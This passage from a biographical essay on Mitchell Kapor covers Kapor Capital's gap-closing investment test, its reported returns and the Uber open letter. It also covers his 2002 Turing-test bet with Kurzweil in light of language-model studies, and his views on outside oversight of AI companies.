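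Kapor Capital backed a white man whose company made a wearable monitor to help prevent premature births, which are more common among low-income women of color. A women's health fund later refused to invest in the company because its founder was a man.

Kapor calls the diversity of his firm's founders a by-product of this approach, but the firm also seeks it directly. Kapor Capital's *2024 Impact Report* (2024) named the diversity of a start-up's team as one of the three things the firm considers, and said the firm was putting extra effort into finding companies with women founders. Background therefore affects where the firm looks and how it judges a team, though the firm won't back a business that fails the gap-closing test.

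The share of companies with at least one underrepresented founder rose from 55 percent in the first fund to 82 percent in the third. This broad category includes immigrants, LGBTQ founders and women of all backgrounds.

### After the investment

In 2016 the firm and a group of its chief executives drew up the Founders' Commitment. Companies that sign it set diversity goals suited to their size and report on them to investors every quarter. They also pay for tools or training to reduce bias in hiring, organize volunteering, and attend sessions on what works. The commitment sets no quotas, but the firm writes it into the terms of the investment.

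Companies must also report measures of their social impact along with financial results. Kapor wrote that the firm has refused further money to more than one company that made no serious effort on the commitment. He compared this to refusing to fund a founder who sets sales targets and then ignores them.

### One company put through the test

Promise, a Kapor Capital portfolio company, sells software that lets utilities and government agencies offer payment plans to people who have fallen behind on their bills.

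| Question | Promise |
|---|---|
| Who benefits? | People who owe money for water, electricity or gas |
| Is the benefit meaningful? | An affordable plan can keep a household from losing service |
| Can the firm measure it? | Customers on Promise's plans repay close to 95 percent |
| Does it grow with the company? | Each new utility brings in more people with unpaid bills |

Promise also has a plausible way to make money, because utilities collect payments they would otherwise write off.

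The evidence that Promise helps poor households is weaker than its fit with Kapor's goals. Kapor Capital compared Promise's usual rate of 95 percent with the lowest collection rates elsewhere ("as low as 13%"). People who sign up for a plan may also already be more willing to pay, and repayment benefits the utility whether or not it helps the customer. By Kapor's standard, an education product counts only if it narrows the gap between disadvantaged students and others. The equivalent for Promise would be fewer shut-offs among poor households, but Kapor Capital gave no figure for that.

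Promise had also changed its business since 2019, when Kapor Capital described it as an alternative to cash bail for people in jail. Seed-stage companies often change course, so the firm cares about a founder's commitment to the mission and makes its later support depend on that commitment.

### Evidence on returns

Kapor Capital published its returns for the first time in May 2019. The figures covered the 102 companies in which it first invested between 2011 and 2017, and Axios' *Kapor Capital wants to dispel myths about do-good investing* (2019) put the total invested at about $60 million. The firm compared itself with other venture funds under $100 million, using top-quarter thresholds from the data companies PitchBook and Cambridge Associates.

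| Measure, as of 30 September 2018 | Kapor Capital | PitchBook threshold | Cambridge Associates threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal rate of return | 29.02% | 25.96% | 26.50% |
| Total value to paid-in | 3.0 | 2.39 | 1.86 |

The internal rate of return is the yearly growth rate that would turn investors' contributions, given the dates they made them, into the money they have received plus the value of their remaining holdings. Total value to paid-in is the money already returned plus the value of the remaining holdings, divided by the money invested. A ratio of 3.0 meant that every dollar invested had become three dollars, at least on paper.

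The returns were on paper because the firm could not yet sell most of its holdings. It valued them at the price investors had paid in each company's latest funding round. This is standard practice, but those prices can fall a long way before anyone gets cash. As a rough calculation, if the firm had invested all its money on one day, the money would have tripled in about 4.3 years at 29 percent a year. A final value only 8 percent lower would then have reduced the annual return to the Cambridge threshold. The firm had a wider lead in total value.

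The firm left out Uber and Twilio, a communications software company, because it had invested in both before 2011. Including them would have raised the returns sharply, so leaving them out was fair and even conservative. But the firm chose the period, did the calculation and published the result itself.

In 2024 Kapor Capital reported 138 active investments, $224 million under management, and seven companies worth more than $1 billion each. Its companies had raised $12.3 billion in all. These figures show the size of the portfolio and other investors' interest in it, but not what the firm earned. Kapor was still using the 2018 returns in his thesis in 2025.

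### Does the rule cost money, and can anyone measure the good it does?

The standard objection is that a rule can only take choices away. An investor without the rule can still buy every gap-closing company, along with any others, so in principle the rule can never help. It could greatly reduce returns in venture capital, where a few huge successes produce most of the profit. Uber was one such success, and it isn't obvious that it would have passed the test, since Kapor himself thought it had large effects of both kinds.

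The Kapors answered in *Closing the Equity Gap* (2023), a book about the firm and its founders. They argue mainly that ordinary investors already limit their choices, without admitting it, by favouring elite degrees and people they know, so an investor who looks elsewhere can find good companies that others miss. One of the book's examples is Ruben Harris, who came from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where he knew only people he had met on Twitter. He later co-founded Career Karma, which helps people from unusual backgrounds train for technology jobs. The Kapors wrote that "no one else could have founded" it.

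This is a good answer to the claim that the rule must cost money. If most investors are overlooking people like Harris, a rule that sends Kapor Capital to look for them could increase its returns. Stories about successful founders can't show whether it does, because conventional firms have them too. The 2018 returns are better evidence, but a quarter of all funds reach the top quarter by definition, and Kapor's decades of experience and famous name may have helped. In the introduction to his thesis, he called the results an "existence proof" that impact need not reduce returns. By the end he called the evidence "suggestive, not conclusive", which seems more accurate.

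Measuring the social benefit is harder. Kapor opposes a single score for all companies, because a business might offset poor wages with points for keeping textiles out of landfill. He prefers a separate measure for each sector, such as the number of students a company reaches in low-income schools or the number of people with poor credit it helps. This is sensible, but separate measures make it hard to say how much good the whole portfolio does.

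In 2024 the firm reported more than 320 million students served, 13.8 million patients served and 7,000 job placements since 2011. The totals came from company surveys, which the firm said it verified, and covered about 54 percent of its companies. Most of the totals count users, and a company can serve millions of students without narrowing any gap between them, so these figures do not meet Kapor's own test. He noted that Reach Capital, an education investor, often relies on outside evaluations as its companies mature, and suggested that his firm could adopt Reach's way of measuring impact over time.

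### The open letter to Uber

Kapor committed money to Uber's first funding round in 2009, before Travis Kalanick became chief executive. In the following years he and Kapor Klein tried privately to improve the company's culture, and she gave a talk there on hidden bias in early 2015. She kept quiet when critics asked her about Uber.

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company and of managers who ignored her complaints. Fortune (2017) reported the Kapors' public response on 23 February, four days after Fowler's post. In the Kapor Center's *An Open Letter to The Uber Board and Investors*, the Kapors wrote that they had "hit a dead end" trying to influence the company from the inside.

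The Kapors objected most specifically to the people Uber had chosen to run its investigation. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, had already lobbied for the company. Arianna Huffington sat on its board, and the head of human resources reported to Kalanick's executive team. The Kapors wanted an independent inquiry and a possible overhaul of Uber's policies, complaint systems and training, but they did not ask Kalanick to resign. They also told the other investors that the public would judge them by their actions.

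Some investors thought the letter disloyal. Jason Calacanis, the only one who would speak on the record to NPR, said that shareholders should "speak with one voice" and work on the problem first, because a public attack gives the company a second crisis to manage. He also thought that a company like Uber needed a hard-charging leader early on and could turn to culture after it had won some market share. Other investors used the letter to try to lure away Genius Plaza, an education company in Kapor Capital's portfolio, by warning that the Kapors might one day treat it the same way.

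The Kapors had already tried a private approach for years, which weakens Calacanis's first point. His second is hard to reconcile with what happened next. Holder's team delivered a harsh report in June, and Uber's board voted unanimously to adopt its recommendations. On 20 June two venture capitalists handed Kalanick a letter from five investment firms asking him to resign immediately and permanently, and he stepped down. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduced the letter after a court unsealed it.

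The five investors held about 40 percent of Uber's voting shares, which gave them power the Kapors lacked. They also cited other problems, including a trade-secrets lawsuit and the lack of a qualified finance chief. The Kapors' letter probably made it harder for other investors to stay silent, but Fowler's account and the votes of the large shareholders did more to remove Kalanick. That same month the Kapors said Uber deserved "some room" to carry out its reforms.

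### New partners and an old degree

In 2022 the Kapors handed Kapor Capital to Brian Dixon and Ulili Onovakpuri, as they announced in the Kapor Center's *Stepping Back for a Launch Forward* (2022). Both had risen through the Kapors' programs. Onovakpuri attended Berkeley with a scholarship from Kapor Klein, and in 2011 she started the firm's summer program for young people interested in venture capital. Dixon was the program's first participant and became a partner at the firm in 2015.

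That September the new managing partners announced a third fund of $126 million, the firm's largest. Kapor Capital (2022) named the Ford Foundation, Bank of America and PayPal among its backers. ImpactAlpha's *Kapor Capital attracts outside investors to $126 million fund* noted that the firm had previously invested the Kapors' own money. The third fund was therefore the first to give a range of outside institutions a stake in whether the firm's method made money. By July 2024 the fund had invested $35.6 million in 34 start-ups.

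Kapor's master's thesis came about after Bill Aulet, who teaches entrepreneurship at MIT, invited him to give a lecture and teased him about never having graduated. Kapor replied that he had been only two courses short when he left the Sloan School. MIT does not award honorary degrees, but it let him write a thesis in place of the two courses, with Aulet as his adviser. He received his degree on 29 May 2025, at the age of 74. Aulet recalled in Disciplined Entrepreneurship that Kapor had once declined to invest in his start-up but had given him good advice.

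## His views on artificial intelligence, from the 2002 bet to the present

In 2002, a year into his work on Chandler, Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that machines would not pass the Turing test. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a Long Now Foundation service that records public bets on the future. When the service opened, WIRED's *Wanna Bet* (2002) explained that each bettor names a non-profit to receive the money and that the stakes count as charitable donations from the day of the bet. According to the wager's page, *Bet 1*, $20,000 will go to EFF if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

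### The rules

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 but didn't specify how long the conversations should last or how sharp the judges should be. Kurzweil filled these gaps after consulting Kapor. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges question one computer and three people by text. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All four try to seem human and may invent their life stories.

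A committee of three chooses the judges and the human participants. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat, which they can give to a representative, and together they pick the third member.

To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A machine could therefore convince every judge and still fail because two of the people seemed slightly more human.

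A machine so good that the judges could only rank the candidates at random would still pass the ranking part of the test only about 56 percent of the time. The rules require at least three trials but don't specify how many the machine must pass. With three trials, this machine would pass at least one about 92 percent of the time and all three about 18 percent of the time. The committee would have to decide how many passes are needed, preferably before anyone knows the results.

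The last session is due in 2029. Kurzweil or a committee member can call an earlier one by finding the money for it, but nobody appears to have done so.

### Kapor's argument and Kurzweil's reply

In his argument on the Long Bets page, Kapor starts from the premises that people have bodies and live in physical surroundings, that their emotions shape what they can think, and that they are conscious. He says people learn mainly by experience, with book learning added on top. Much of what they know is therefore tacit, meaning they can use it but can't put it into words. A cyclist keeps her balance, for instance, without being able to explain how.

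Kurzweil expected a machine to get much of its knowledge by reading. Kapor replied that what people never write down "will not be found in books", so the machine would have gaps where human experience matters most. He argued that a smart judge trying to expose it would ask about those gaps, and it would fail.

Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both depended on recalling facts. IBM's Watson did win *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He didn't think computers were useless or AI research was a fraud, but he had watched investors put large sums into expert systems in the 1980s, programs that were supposed to match human specialists and turned out to work only in narrow areas. He also distrusted the comparison of the brain to a computer. Earlier scientists had compared it to a telephone switchboard, and he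 expected the newer metaphor to fall out of use too.

Kurzweil agreed that the test was demanding, and wrote that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a properly designed version without intelligence "at a fully human level". He based his optimism on the exponential growth of computing. He expected ordinary chips to match the brain's processing capacity before 2020, and scientists to work out the brain's methods by scanning it in ever finer detail. Engineers would then build a machine on the same principles and educate it, partly by having it read all of human literature and millions of websites.

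Kurzweil answered Kapor's objection about the body by saying that a virtual one would do. He also pointed out that the Turing test measures whether a machine reacts convincingly, not whether it feels emotion. This is a strong reply, because the judges see only text. Kapor needed to show that nobody can write convincingly about an experience they haven't had, but novelists often do. He could still fairly say that a novelist who has never been to war has been frightened, and a computer has not.

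Kapor ended by saying that Kurzweil was smarter than any machine was going to be. In his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil wrote that he wished this were true, given everything he wanted to read with his "mere hundred trillion connections".

### What language models did to the argument

Language models like those behind ChatGPT learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers, and many models also train on images. This training is much closer to the method Kapor said would fail than to the brain scanning central to Kurzweil's forecast. If Kurzweil wins the bet, it will be largely for a reason he treated as secondary.

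Kapor's argument now seems weakest where it assumes that tacit knowledge is absent from text. Although no single book explains what it is like to burn your tongue on coffee or sit through an awkward dinner, millions of people have mentioned such things in passing, and a model trained on all of them can pick up patterns that none of the writers set out to explain. The model doesn't need to be able to ride a bicycle, because the judge will only ask it to talk about riding one.

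Part of the argument still holds. In two hours, a judge can ask about many situations that nobody has written about. For example, the judge could ask a candidate to balance a shoe on one hand and describe what the wrist does. A machine can make up answers, but it has to keep them consistent with everything else it has claimed.

### Five minutes and two hours

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the best-known test of recent models, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their 284 participants played 1,023 rounds. In each round, an interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, then chose which was the human. Interrogators who were guessing would have chosen the machine half the time.

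The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of rounds when the researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture. Without those instructions, they picked it in 36 percent. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, playing the same role, in 56 percent of rounds, about as often as they picked the people it was up against.

The gap between 73 and 36 percent is awkward for both men. The model had the same knowledge in both conditions, and only its instructions changed. The interrogators were evidently responding largely to the model's manner, so the result is weak evidence of whether it had the tacit knowledge Kapor thought it would lack. The gap also suggests that a model can pass a short test with something like the tricks Kurzweil had ruled out. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, fooled interrogators 23 percent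 of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did when it wasn't given a character to play.

The study was also much easier on the machine than the bet would be.

| | The bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes, shared between two |
| Judges | Three people chosen by the committee | Study participants |
| People alongside the machine | Three | One |
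| To pass | Convince two judges, and rank level with or above two of the people | Be chosen at least as often as the person |
| Invented life story | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row matters because critics sometimes treat the invented character as cheating. Under the rules Kapor agreed to, it isn't.

Nobody appears to have published a test close to two hours long, and the evidence from shorter ones is mixed on whether more time would help the judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), by Hager, Rathi and colleagues, including Jones, reused the transcripts to test how well computer programs could pick out the human. It found that longer conversations were not simply easier to tell apart, but all the transcripts came from five-minute rounds, and few were very long. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who read online group discussions identified the human ones 61 percent of the time.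 They did better as threads grew to eight posts, then fell back almost to guessing at sixteen. However, those readers couldn't ask questions, and Kapor was counting on questioning.

Machines pass as human much less often when they have to speak. In the English part of *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best speech system to be human 38 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real people. This doesn't help Kapor, because the bet allows only text.

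Detection software might have helped him more. In the benchmark from Hager and colleagues, the commercial detector GPTZero picked the human conversation 89 percent of the time, against about 55 percent for the original interrogators. GPTZero also stayed accurate when the models played a character, while the interrogators' accuracy fell to 40 percent, below chance. But the bet's rules bar judges whose intelligence is enhanced by a machine, even an external one, so a judge could not consult a detector.

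Kurzweil has his own reasons not to claim victory from a short test. In 2014, contest organizers announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found it lacking and predicted that many dubious claims would come before a real success.

Forecasters still favoured Kurzweil in their latest estimates. In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed an 85 percent chance that a machine would pass the bet's version of the test in time, based on predictions from 524 forecasters. For a long test with informed, adversarial judges, the site's median date was April 2029, close to the deadline. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil only a 60 percent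 chance. Their question required the Long Now Foundation to declare him the winner, so the odds also reflected the risk that something would go wrong with the arrangements.

Models have improved since both forecasts, and Kurzweil looks more likely to win. Kapor's best chance is probably that a determined judge identifies the machine during a two-hour interview, and his next best is that the machine has bad luck in the ranking. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the bet since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

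### Who should restrain the AI companies

In December 2025, Kapor discussed AI at length with Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School on the podcast *The Road to Accountable AI*, focusing on power. According to the episode summary, he said AI was a huge wave of disruption, but also a chance to avoid the mistakes of social media and the early internet. He thought technologists overestimate technology's ability to solve human problems and underestimate the harm it can do. In 2002 he had accused AI's most ambitious researchers of overestimating what their machines would be able to do, but by 2025 he was more worried about how people would use machines that worked.

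Kapor expects self-regulation by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to fail because the incentives to accumulate wealth and power are too strong, so he wants outside pressure and oversight. Self-regulation could fail even if everyone at the companies were honest. An executive who sincerely wants to delay a risky product might still release it because a competitor is about to release one and investors are waiting.

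Kapor was more hopeful about companies in 1993, when he thought they might build an open network because it would be profitable, with government rules as a fallback. His experience with Uber, where private persuasion failed for years, may have made him less hopeful.

There is a reasonable case for letting the companies do more of the work. They know their systems best, and they can change a test or a safeguard in days, while a legislature may take years. The leading laboratories also published safety policies before any American law required them to. A company whose product causes a disaster stands to lose customers and face lawsuits, so its interests partly overlap with the public's.

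Google has proposed a way to use this expertise without relying on goodwill alone. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, described the plan to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier on a Lawfare podcast (Frazier and Walker, 2026). An independent, industry-based body would govern the most advanced models, with a federal agency overseeing it, and existing laws would cover less capable systems. The plan is based on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police themselves, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, which makes it far stronger than a voluntary promise.

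The proposal answers part of Kapor's objection, because companies would no longer be free to drop a rule when it became expensive. Giving a government agency final authority is also a concession to him. The proposal's success would depend on whether that agency had the staff and the willingness to overrule the industry. No single firm dominates FINRA, which supervises thousands, but a body for frontier AI would have only a handful of important members, each able to put a lot of pressure on it.

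### What philanthropy can add

Kapor argued in the interview that foundations can make a real difference with well-aimed projects while spending much less than the laboratories, provided they understand the technology. He wants foundations to learn how AI works and build up their technical staff. He noted that some have begun hiring chief technology officers.

This is plausible because checking a system usually costs far less than building one. A foundation can pay for an independent study of a hiring program, or for a lawyer for someone it wrongly rejected. EFF's early court cases worked in much the same way. But outside researchers can examine only what a company lets them see, and a foundation can't compel the company to open its files. Philanthropy is therefore more useful as a supplement to legal oversight than as a replacement for it.

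Kapor has backed this view with his foundation's money. The Kapor Foundation has published principles for AI, and in 2024 it took part in a joint $25 million commitment. In October 2025 it joined Humanity AI, for which ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years. Kapor sits on the steering committee. The other members include the Mellon Foundation, which helped pay for Chandler, and the Mozilla Foundation, whose first board he chaired.

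Humanity AI's five subjects are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Its ten member foundations make some grants individually and others through a common fund, whose first grants are planned for 2026. Their combined pledge averages $100 million a year, or about $20 million for each subject if divided equally.
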